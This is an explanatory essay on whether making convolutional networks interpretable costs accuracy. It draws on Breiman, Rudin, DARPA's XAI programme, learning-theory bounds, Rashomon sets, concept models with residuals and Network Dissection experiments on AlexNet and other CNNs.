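# Interpretability and accuracy in convolutional networks: is there a trade-off, and does built-in domain knowledge avoid it?

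## What the trade-off claim says and how it can be tested

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images, sounds or other sequences into classes. It slides small pattern detectors over the input and combines their responses across several layers. People use CNNs to read handwriting, find tumours on scans and recognise spoken words. They are often very accurate, but a typical CNN contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network classified a particular photograph as "sparrow".

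Researchers have therefore tried to build CNNs whose workings people can understand. Many expect such networks to be less accurate, and call this expected loss the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. Others disagree that accuracy has to fall, and some point to networks with built-in domain knowledge, where the designer bases part of the network on what is already known about the subject, such as sound or DNA.

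### How a CNN turns an input into a class

To a network, a grey image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, its weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. Take a tiny image, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter two pixels wide and two high:

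```
image           filter      feature map
0  0  9  9      -1  1       0  18  0
0  0  9  9      -1  1       0  18  0
0  0  9  9
```

Where the filter covers only dark pixels, the sum is 0. Where it crosses the border, the sum is (−1×0) + (1×9) + (−1×0) + (1×9) = 18. Where it covers only bright pixels, the nines cancel and the sum is 0 again. The grid of these sums is the filter's feature map, and high values in this one mark a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. In a real CNN, the weights are learned in training rather than being chosen by a person. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on the training examples.

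Most CNNs then set negative responses to zero and apply pooling, which keeps only the largest (or the average) value in each neighbourhood, so a pattern's exact position matters less. Pooling over this whole small map leaves the single number 18. The next layer's filters slide over the stack of feature maps from the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of patterns, such as edges that meet in a corner, or corners arranged like a window.

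The network ends with a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies each pooled value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the toy network has a second filter, which detects level edges and has a pooled value of 0 on this image. If the weights for the two filters are 1 and −1 for the class "upright" and −1 and 1 for the class "level", the scores are 18 and −18, so the output is "upright".

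A person can understand every part of the toy example. A working network may have hundreds of filters in each of dozens of layers, and training doesn't require any of them to match a concept people have a name for. One filter deep in the network may respond to both dogs' faces and car wheels.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Unit-level interpretability is the degree to which a single filter corresponds to one thing a person can name. The edge filter in the toy example has complete unit-level interpretability. This is useful, but it does not show how the network reaches its classification. A classifier may combine five hundred nameable filters at once, and being able to name each one does not make their sum easier to follow.

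A different property is that a layer's parameters have a physical meaning. The designer of a speech network can restrict each filter in the first layer to a single frequency band, so that training sets only two numbers per filter, the band's lower and upper limits in hertz. An engineer can read these limits directly, but the layers above remain as opaque as before.

Decision-level interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how readable parts produced a particular output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a bird classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs and adds up the weighted similarities. The user can see which head and which throat counted, and by how much, but the deep network underneath still determines what makes two heads similar.

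Finally, a person may be able to read the whole model. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example that predicts re-arrest from three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences. Any CNN large enough to be useful is far too complex to read this way.

Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability. For her, a model usually counts as interpretable if its designer has restricted its form, either to help the people who use it or to make it respect known facts about the subject. She allows a spectrum from full transparency to light constraint. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that calling a deep network interpretable because it contains domain knowledge departs from the word's older association with simplicity. Two people can then agree on the facts but disagree about the trade-off, because one means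 that a bird-recognition network with readable comparisons is accurate and the other means that no short formula sorts photographs as well as a deep network does.

All four properties belong to networks that are interpretable by design, meaning they are built or trained so that people can understand part of the computation. A post-hoc explanation describes a network that is already finished. A common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. Post-hoc explanations don't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same and there is no trade-off.

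A separate explanation of a network may be false. Rudin argues that an explanation perfectly faithful to a model would be the model itself, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, think her argument is too sweeping. They cite tests in which some saliency methods were sensitive to what the network had learned and others were not, and they add that even an incomplete map can reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant. Both points can be right, but neither addresses whether a network designed to be interpretable must be less accurate.

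### Where the claim comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic statement of the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), which described two cultures. Most statisticians assumed a simple equation for how nature produces the data and estimated its coefficients. A minority, many of them outside statistics, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for whatever algorithm predicted best. Breiman sided with the minority and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma", writing that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

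His evidence came from comparing decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-no questions, with random forests, which combine the votes of a hundred or so partly randomised trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Using a forest instead of one tree reduced the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set and from 12.4% to 3.4% on a set of printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes set. For the smaller data sets he averaged the results over 100 random splits, a more careful method than many later comparisons used.

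Breiman did not conclude that one must choose between interpretability and accuracy. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", he wrote, and he supported this with data from 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, the readable model that doctors favour, had an error of 17.4%, and its coefficients indicated that variables 7 and 11 were important. A random forest had an error of 12.3%. Breiman scrambled one variable at a time, measured how much the forest's error rose, and found that it relied on variables 12 and 17. Either of these alone gave an error of 14.3%, while variables 7 and 11 by themselves gave 22.9%, so the logistic regression was misleading about which variables mattered.

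Breiman's paper also describes a case that points the other way. As a consultant in the 1970s, he had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. He researched the hallmarks of chlorine in a spectrum, turned them into 1,500 yes-no questions and used a decision tree to choose among them. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. This is an early example of domain knowledge making a readable model accurate, but it does not show that readability came without a loss of accuracy, because there was no forest to compare the tree with.

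DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They illustrate it with a chart they call "notional", which has deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. The programme paid eleven teams to develop methods that would be easier to explain and still perform well. Slides on the programme from 2021, hosted by the National Academies, carry the heading "XAI can improve ML performance". They describe a technique that corrects an image classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a decision with the evidence from training.

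Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Producing it from an experiment would require comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, which would be unfair. She adds that one can always create a trade-off by removing parts of a good model until it performs worse.

Her positive argument rests mostly on tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past offences. She reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and improved performance by far more. More generally, she argues that when very many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely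 to be simple.

Rudin's own work gives reason to doubt how much of this carries over to CNNs. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems where the input determines the outcome. Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is a problem of the first kind, while recognizing a chair in a picture is of the second, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate problems of the second kind. Her case for images therefore depends on examples, chiefly the bird classifier, which she described in 2018 as "approximately as accurate" as the networks it came from.

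Crook and colleagues note that engineers wrote image features by hand for decades with inadequate results, and that performance jumped when networks began to learn their own. They think the most likely explanation is that some tasks depend on patterns too intricate for anyone to state simply. If so, a designer who fixes part of a CNN in advance assumes that human knowledge is good enough for that part.

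### Three claims under one name

The strongest version of the trade-off claim is that, on every task, a more readable model must be less accurate. One sound counterexample refutes it, and Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. Crook and colleagues make a more defensible claim, that for *some* real tasks any gain in performance must reduce explainability. An accurate, readable bird classifier does not refute this, because the claim may hold for some other task. Refuting it for a given task requires a readable network that matches the best opaque one on that task.

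The law is also hard to prove. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof, and they contrast this with the conflict between certain measures of fairness, which has been proved in an impossibility theorem. A similar theorem about accuracy and interpretability would be hard even to state, because accuracy is defined narrowly but interpretability only vaguely. A failed attempt to build a network that is both interpretable and accurate is weak evidence for the law, since the designer may have picked a bad constraint or trained the network badly.

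A weaker claim is that interpretable networks are usually less accurate in practice. A single counterexample would not refute this, but a broad set of fair comparisons, chosen without regard to the outcome, would count against it if the typical loss of accuracy were close to zero. Published papers are a poor substitute for such a set, because researchers who design interpretable networks have little reason to publish the ones that are much less accurate.

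The weakest form of the claim is that, among today's models, the more accurate ones tend to be harder to interpret. Even if someone added data to DARPA's chart, it could show at most this correlation. To test it, one would measure accuracy and interpretability across many existing networks and see whether one falls as the other rises. The result would not show whether constraining a network to make it interpretable reduces its accuracy, since opaque models may be more accurate because more people have spent more years improving them.

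### What a fair comparison needs

The usual experiment compares an interpretable network with a baseline, an ordinary network doing the same task. If the baseline is identical except for the constraint that makes the other network interpretable, the comparison isolates the effect of that constraint. If the baseline is the best existing network for the task, the comparison shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the interpretable network. An interpretable network can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

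Both networks also need the same effort in tuning, which means choosing settings such as the size of the training steps. Unequal effort can favor either one. If researchers spend months on a new design and take the baseline off the shelf, the comparison will make the design look better than it is. But ordinary networks benefit from years of accumulated tricks, and Rudin remarks that nobody had yet worked out the equivalent ones for her group's bird classifier.

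The two networks need the same labels as well as the same images. If one is trained on species names and the positions of beaks and wings, and the other only on species names, the experiment partly measures the value of the extra labels. Pretraining, the common practice of starting from weights learned on a larger collection of images, raises the same problem. If only one network is pretrained, the difference in accuracy is little evidence of how interpretability affects accuracy.

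Chance also affects measured accuracy. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen test images has a standard error of about one percentage point. Random starting weights add further variation, so each network needs several training runs. Rudin recalls that machine-learning papers used to be full of tiny gains that everyone distrusted, some of which came from uneven preprocessing or from repeating a run until it gave the desired result. A claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy, or even improves it, deserves the same suspicion when it rests on a difference of half a percentage point in a single run.

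Training a network several times shows whether its interpretation is stable, as well as its accuracy. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. If a constrained network is equally accurate on every run but its interpretable part differs each time, scientists should be cautious about treating any one interpretation as a discovery.

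Researchers most often neglect the requirement to measure interpretability independently. If a designer forces a filter to pass one band of frequencies, reporting that it does so only restates the design. An independent measure would test whether a person can do something with the filter that they could not do with an ordinary one, such as predict an output or spot an error. Few researchers have tested this. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 126 of them, or 0.7%, included validation of their methods with people.

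Not all of the existing checks are encouraging. Grote and Buchholz describe an experiment in which participants could follow a simple model's predictions better than a complex one's, but made no better decisions and could not correct the simple model's mistakes. They warn against reading too much into such studies, whose participants are mostly students or online workers with no expertise and little at stake. Gunning and Aha describe DARPA's evaluation plan, which included a control in which users do the same task with a state-of-the-art system that gives no explanations. Few papers on interpretable CNNs have included a comparable control.

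## Why a constraint can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it

To make a CNN interpretable, a designer usually has to restrict what it can compute. For example, a filter may pass only one band of frequencies, or a class score may depend only on how closely parts of a bird match stored examples. Training then has fewer networks to choose from. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study what happens to accuracy when training must pick from the interpretable models. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can judge whether each possible model is interpretable.

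### Choosing from a smaller set

The interpretable models, H_I, are a subset of the full set of models, H, so the lowest training error in H can't be higher than the lowest in H_I. This is true whatever "interpretable" means. It is also true of error on new data, where the best model in H is at least as good as the best in H_I.

Networks are trained to make as few errors as possible on the training examples, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best on new data. Suppose a network has to tell sparrows from finches and, by chance, most of the sparrow photographs in the training set have a bright top-left corner. An unconstrained network can reduce its training error by using the corner. A network that can only compare parts of birds will make more mistakes on the training photographs but fewer on new ones, where the brightness of the corner is unrelated to the species.

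The analysis requires that the set H_I does not depend on the training examples. A limit on the depth of a decision tree meets this condition. The bird classifier described earlier does not quite meet it, because the parts it stores must come from its training photographs. Dziugaite and colleagues list such cases as an open problem, so their results are unproven for some interpretable CNNs, though they can still serve as a guide.

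### Approximation error and estimation error

If the input doesn't fully determine the class, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. Any error beyond that has two parts. Approximation error is the gap in error between the best classifier the constraint allows and the best possible one. Estimation error is the additional error that arises when training on limited data produces a classifier other than the best one allowed.

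A constraint can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error because it leaves fewer models that fit the training examples by accident. The network becomes less accurate if approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls, and more accurate if it rises by less. If the two changes cancel, accuracy stays the same.

A toy example shows how the result depends on the amount of data. Suppose that estimation error is 0.1 × √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters a model learns and n is the number of training examples. The free model has 10,000 parameters and no approximation error. The constrained model has 100 parameters, and the constraint costs it one percentage point of approximation error. Leaving out the unavoidable mistakes, which are the same for both, their errors are:

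| Training examples | Free model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% + 1% = 2% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 1% + 0.3% = 1.3% |
| 810,000 | 1.1% | 1% + 0.1% = 1.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.3% | 1% + 0.03% = 1.03% |

With 10,000 examples, the constrained model is far more accurate. The two models are equally accurate at 810,000, and the free model is more accurate with any larger number, because more data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. Interpretability therefore improves accuracy in a test with 10,000 examples and reduces it in one with ten million, so a conclusion drawn from either test alone may not hold for other amounts of data.

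The crossing point also depends on the constraint's approximation error. If that error were five points instead of one, the models would be equally accurate at 32,400 examples. If it were more than nine points, the constrained model would already be less accurate at 10,000.

Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a set of models contains a nearly perfect one, the set's estimation error may shrink in proportion to p/n, much faster than √(p/n). If the free model in the toy example improved this fast, starting from the same 10% at 10,000 examples, it would catch up at about 73,000 examples instead of 810,000. A photograph usually contains enough information to identify what is in it, so a large CNN may need less data to overtake a constrained one than the √(p/n) formula suggests.

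### Why counting parameters is not enough

The square root in the toy formula comes from a standard result. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, present its simplest form, the Occam's razor bound. Take a finite set of models, and let |F| be their number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model in the set exceeds its training error by no more than

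√( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If a model has p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2^(32p) possible models, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22p. The bound therefore grows roughly with √(p/n).

The bound is only an upper limit, though, and it is useless for large networks. For the free model in the toy example, with 10,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, it limits the gap to about 333 percentage points, but no gap can exceed 100. (The factor of 0.1 in the toy formula makes the arithmetic easy.) Real CNNs often have many more parameters than training images and still do well on new images.

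Part of the reason is that training favors some networks in the set over others. It takes small steps based on small random batches of examples, and engineers often stop it when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. Rudin and Carlson call this procedure an implicit penalty on complexity, and say that theory does not yet explain it well. The data also matter, because a set of models may be able to produce a huge variety of answers on arbitrary inputs but only a modest variety on the photographs people actually take.

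A constraint that removes 99% of the parameters may reduce estimation error by less than the toy example suggests, because ordinary training may already avoid most of the networks the constraint rules out. Many constraints also remove a much smaller share of the parameters. For example, limiting each first-layer filter in a speech network to two learned numbers reduces the number of parameters in that layer only.

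### When the constraint is true of the task

The toy example takes the cost of the constraint as given. In practice, this cost depends on whether the designer's assumption is correct.

Convolution is itself a constraint based on domain knowledge. The tiny image in the previous section has 12 pixels, and its feature map has 6 values. A layer with no constraint would connect every pixel to every value, which takes 72 weights. The filter has 4 weights and reuses them at every position. Anyone who uses it assumes that an edge on the left of an image is the same kind of thing as an edge on the right. This is true for most photographs, so the constraint keeps the good networks and mainly rules out those that would have had to learn the same edge detector several times. It makes learning easier without making the network readable, which shows that a constraint improves accuracy when its assumption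 is true, even if it doesn't make the network interpretable.

An arbitrary constraint can remove just as many parameters and make the error much larger. If the designer of the toy model froze 9,900 of its parameters at random values, the best remaining model might be 30 points worse than the best possible one. With 10,000 training examples, the total error would then be 31% instead of 2%. If the designer instead used a fact about the task that kept the best possible model in the set, the error would be 1%, and the free model would never catch up, however much data it had.

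Most domain knowledge falls between these cases because it is only approximately true or is incomplete. A network built around such knowledge should have its largest advantage over its baseline when training data are scarce, and that advantage should shrink or reverse as data are added. Constraining only one layer limits any loss of accuracy. For example, if a useful sound pattern spans two frequency bands and each first-layer filter can pass only one, an unconstrained later layer can still combine the two. But the network then detects the pattern in a layer that people can't interpret.

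### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin expects to find a simple model wherever many different models are about equally accurate. Breiman called having many such models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalized this idea in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Their Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set. They also define a version based on true error, which nobody can measure exactly.

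Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are good in this second sense. If the 526 simple models were a random sample of the 100,000, the chance that none of them was good would be about 0.5% (0.99^526), so at least one simple model would almost certainly be accurate enough. If only 0.1% of the models were good, that chance would be 59%, and reaching the three researchers' guarantee of at least 99% would take a sample of 5,156.

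Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They prove a second theorem that does not assume random sampling. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple one near it with almost the same outputs, and that a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only slightly. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. If the simple models are clustered in one region, even a large Rashomon set can contain none of them.

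For CNNs, the first assumption already contains most of the disputed claim. It would mean that every accurate network has an interpretable counterpart that behaves almost identically, which believers in the trade-off deny. Mathematicians have proved such results for some kinds of function. For instance, enough flat steps can closely approximate a curve that varies within fixed limits, but there may be far too many steps for anyone to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

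They suggest treating similar accuracy from very different algorithms on the same data as a hint that the Rashomon set is large. This similarity is common on tables of meaningful variables but generally absent on raw pixels. Rudin and Carlson advise people with raw images, or with large differences between algorithms, to consider a neural network. For photographs, the differences in accuracy are therefore some evidence that simple, equally accurate alternatives are not easy to find.

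Label noise helps to explain the difference. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise makes training results less reliable, which leads analysts to choose from a simpler set of models, and that a larger share of that set performs close to the best. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. Its measured error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of its errors across examples rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This higher variance makes the training examples a poorer guide to the best model. When the researchers added label noise to four real data sets, the gap between training and test error grew, and the usual method of choosing a decision tree's depth selected shallower trees.

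In the toy example, noise raises estimation error, so a constraint can reduce it by more. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where the input determines the label, as in recognising everyday objects. A scan doesn't fully determine whether a patient will fall ill within a year, so on that task a constrained network has a better chance of matching the accuracy of an unconstrained one.

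The Rashomon argument makes it reasonable to look for an accurate and interpretable CNN, but it doesn't establish that one exists, because a large set of accurate models may also lack an interpretable one. The 64 filters in a CNN layer can be put in about 10^89 different orders. If the next layer's weights are rearranged to match, all these networks give identical outputs, and none is easier to read than the others. Semenova and colleagues recognise that counting parameter settings can inflate the set in this way, and they propose counting distinct patterns of predictions instead. Even then, a "simple" model in their theorems is only a member of a smaller or less complex set. If 20% of the filters in one accurate network match nameable things and 30% do in another, both networks may still be too unclear for a doctor to check a diagnosis.

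### Restoring accuracy with an unreadable part

More recently, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) claims to remove the trade-off altogether, calling it "an artefact of model design". Its theory sets three requirements for a model that a person with limited time can understand. The model's concepts must mean what the person thinks they mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the person can follow.

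They agree that these requirements can reduce accuracy. A model computes its concepts from the input, so the concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. If a network can describe a fruit only as "round" and "small", it will struggle to tell a plum from a lime. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), avoided this loss by assuming that a small set of variables keeps nearly all the information the task needs. Neural networks often do compress their inputs into such variables, but people may not have names for them.

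The 2026 theory deals with the loss by adding an uninterpretable part, called a residual, that computes a correction from the full input. The model's score is the score from the concepts plus this correction. During training, the residual can learn from the concept part but can't influence it. Anyone can later switch the residual off to recover the purely interpretable model. Under the theory, changing a concept by hand should also change the full model's score by as much as it changes the interpretable model's.

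Barbiero and colleagues tested this on language models trained on short children's stories, with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The perplexity of the model that used only concepts was more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their own design came closest to the ordinary model. When they switched off its residual, its perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model.

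The last result measures the trade-off that the researchers set out to dismiss. The interpretable part alone is much less accurate, and adding the uninterpretable residual restores the accuracy. Suppose the concepts give a photograph a score of 1.2 for "plum", where anything above zero means yes, and the residual contributes −2.0. The total is −0.8, so the model answers "no" even though the concepts alone would give "yes". The design is still useful, because a person can see how large the correction was and can steer the output by changing concepts. In the experiment, such changes affected predictions about twice as strongly as in a model with an unrestricted residual. But the result supports only the claim that a model can have an interpretable part and still be about as accurate as an opaque one, which is narrower than the slogan.

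Results from a much larger language model are similar. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a layer of named concepts, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer lowered performance slightly, and the drop did not grow with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It too has a channel for information that the named concepts miss, which helps to explain why the drop stays small.

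Barbiero and colleagues set aside Steerling-8B's extra channel and found that the model's predictions depended mostly on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 named concepts. They consider even 500 too many for a person to inspect. When they restricted the model to 16 concepts at a time, it predicted less well.

### Whether training can find the readable model

The argument so far assumes that training finds the model with the lowest training error. For CNNs it usually finds only a fairly good one, and Dziugaite and colleagues count the shortfall separately, as optimisation error. Training may therefore fail to find an interpretable model even if a perfectly accurate one exists.

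Their example involves yes-no variables and a rule made of three alternatives, such as "(A and not B) or (C and D) or E". A person can read such a rule easily. But if a widely held belief in the theory of computation is correct, no fast algorithm can reliably learn rules of this kind from examples when it has to give its answer in the same form. Learning becomes fast if the algorithm may rewrite the rule as a long list of three-part conditions that must all be true. With 20 variables there are 64,000 possible conditions. The rule being learned can be written in the short form, so requiring that form adds no approximation error, but it does make the search harder.

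The same difficulty arises with the scoring systems doctors use, in which each symptom adds or subtracts a few points from a patient's risk score. If each of 20 symptoms can have a whole-number score from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10^26 possible systems. Because the scores must be whole numbers, an algorithm can't find the best system by adjusting them in tiny steps, as CNN training does with weights. Rudin and Carlson report that for many problems the best such system fits the data as well as the best unrestricted one, but that finding it takes specialised methods. In these cases, interpretability requires more computing time and expertise but doesn't reduce accuracy.

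Domain knowledge can also make it easier for training to find good filters. An ordinary speech network can represent every filter that a constrained network with filters of the same length can. So if the constrained network is more accurate on new recordings, either there were too few data to single out the good filters, or the ordinary network's training didn't reach them. In the second case, the constrained network may even have the lower training error, which would be impossible if training always minimized that error fully.

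Optimisation error also means that a failed attempt to train an accurate, interpretable CNN is weak evidence that the constraint lowers accuracy. Rudin points out that, without an algorithm that comes close to the best solution, it is difficult to tell whether the constraint or the training caused the failure.

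## Measuring filter interpretability in ordinary networks

Some filters in an ordinary CNN match things people have names for, even though nobody designed them to be readable. In one network trained to recognise places, for example, a filter responds to table lamps. If accuracy and readability conflict, such filters should be rarer in more accurate networks. Checking this requires a measure that works the same way on every network. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built one for CNNs in *Network Dissection*.

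### Matching filters to labelled concepts

The method needs images in which people have already marked where things are. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

A program runs all the images through the network and records every filter's feature map. For each filter, it finds the threshold that its responses exceed at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, and the regions above the threshold form the filter's mask for that image.

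Next, the program compares the mask with the labelled regions for each concept. The score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels that lie in both regions divided by the number that lie in at least one. For example, if a filter's mask covers 10,000 pixels across all the images, lamps cover 15,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both, the score is 2,000 / 23,000, or about 0.09. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the filter counts as a lamp detector. If a filter exceeds the cut-off for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the total. Bau and colleagues call this total the number of unique detectors.

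The cut-off is lenient. If the mask and the labelled regions are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The 0.5% level has more influence on the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, describes a filter that responds most strongly to horses and more weakly to brown things in general. With a looser level, the method labels it a detector of brown.

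Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers. Raters looked at the 15 image patches that a filter responded to most strongly and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer (conv5), raters could confirm a meaning for 194 of the 256 filters. For these filters, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The method also misses concepts that Broden lacks, such as "the corner of a room", and concepts that several filters represent jointly.

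### Scrambling the filters

Earlier work had suggested that a random weighted mixture of filters is just as meaningful as a single filter. If so, randomly mixing all the filters in a layer should leave the number of unique detectors about the same.

Bau and colleagues tested this with a kind of mixing called a rotation. The toy network described earlier has one filter for upright edges and one for level edges. Call their pooled values a and b. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new values:

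u = (a + b) / √2  and  v = (b − a) / √2

An upright edge (a = 18, b = 0) gives u = 12.7 and v = −12.7. A level edge of the same strength gives u = 12.7 and v = 12.7. Because u is now the same for both kinds of edge, it isn't a detector of either. But the network has lost no information. Its score for "upright" used to be a − b, which equals −√2 × v, so a classifier with weights of 0 on u and −√2 on v still gives the upright edge a score of 18.

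The real experiment used the 256 filters in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. If f(x) stands for the 256 responses to an image x and Q for a random rotation, the scrambled responses are r = Q f(x), and each of them mixes all 256 originals. Let g be the rest of the network. The reverse rotation, Qᵀ, undoes the scrambling, so

g(Qᵀ r) = g(f(x))

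for every image. If the next step of the network includes Qᵀ, every prediction stays exactly the same. The number of unique detectors, however, fell by 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many of their detectors.

Because the next layer is given the exact inverse of the rotation, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to use the rotated responses without it. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the later layers to random weights, and retrained those layers on either the original or the rotated responses. The network's accuracy was 50.3% before these changes, 51.9% after retraining on the original responses and 51.7% after retraining on the rotated ones. The 0.2-point gap between the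 retrained networks is too small to suggest that the rotation did any harm.

Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far more readable filters. Discriminative power, or how well a layer's features separate the classes, doesn't require readable filters, so a network's accuracy doesn't show whether its filters are readable.

Taken literally, this result refutes the strongest version of the trade-off claim, but it shows only that one can remove readability without losing accuracy, not that one can add it without losing accuracy. Adding it would require a rotation that turns unreadable filters into readable ones. The scrambled AlexNet has such a rotation, Qᵀ, only because ordinary training had already produced readable filters, and another network may not have one.

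### Detectors and accuracy across trained networks

Bau and colleagues also counted detectors in the last convolutional layer of several well-known CNNs. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and they concluded that deeper networks seem to allow more interpretability. If there were a trade-off, we would expect the opposite, since networks had been made deeper to improve accuracy. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that the count may favour large networks, because a layer with more filters has more chances to match a concept. When they divided the count by the number of filters in the layer, VGG came first.

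The training task also affects the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than the same networks trained to recognise objects, probably because recognising the objects in a scene helps to identify it. Networks trained without human labels, for example by colouring in black-and-white photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors.

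Bau and colleagues tested whether networks with more detectors are also more useful by training a linear classifier on each network's last-layer responses to recognise 40 human actions (the action40 task). Networks with more object detectors tended to give higher accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on three other image collections. But the networks form two clusters, one trained with human labels and one without, and the labelled group has both more detectors and higher accuracy. Human labels could therefore improve both accuracy and agreement with human concepts without either causing the other. The most accurate network on action40, a ResNet trained on objects, also had fewer detectors than the same ResNet trained on scenes.

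Changing one network at a time gives a cleaner comparison. The two papers report four such changes to AlexNet:

| Change | Accuracy | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training without dropout | 50.0% → 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Adding batch normalisation | 50.0% → 50.5% | Far fewer |
| Tripling the filters in conv5 | About 0.5 points lower | Many more |
| Tripling the filters in conv2 to conv5 | About 0.5 points higher | Many more |

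Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's responses to a standard average and spread, which speeds up training. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling also makes it easier for training to rotate the filters, which would have an effect similar to their random rotation.

Batch normalisation is the one change that fits the trade-off exactly, with higher accuracy and fewer detectors. The gain in accuracy is small, but it may be more than chance, because three repeat runs of the unchanged network all gave nearly 50.0%. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout and had the most detectors of all, so a network with it can still have many readable filters.

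The loss of half a point in the third row is also weak evidence that readable filters lower accuracy. The researchers widened conv5 and removed the large, fully connected layers that follow it, so either change could have caused the loss. When they widened the earlier layers as well, accuracy was slightly higher than in the standard network. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 filters, added few new concepts.

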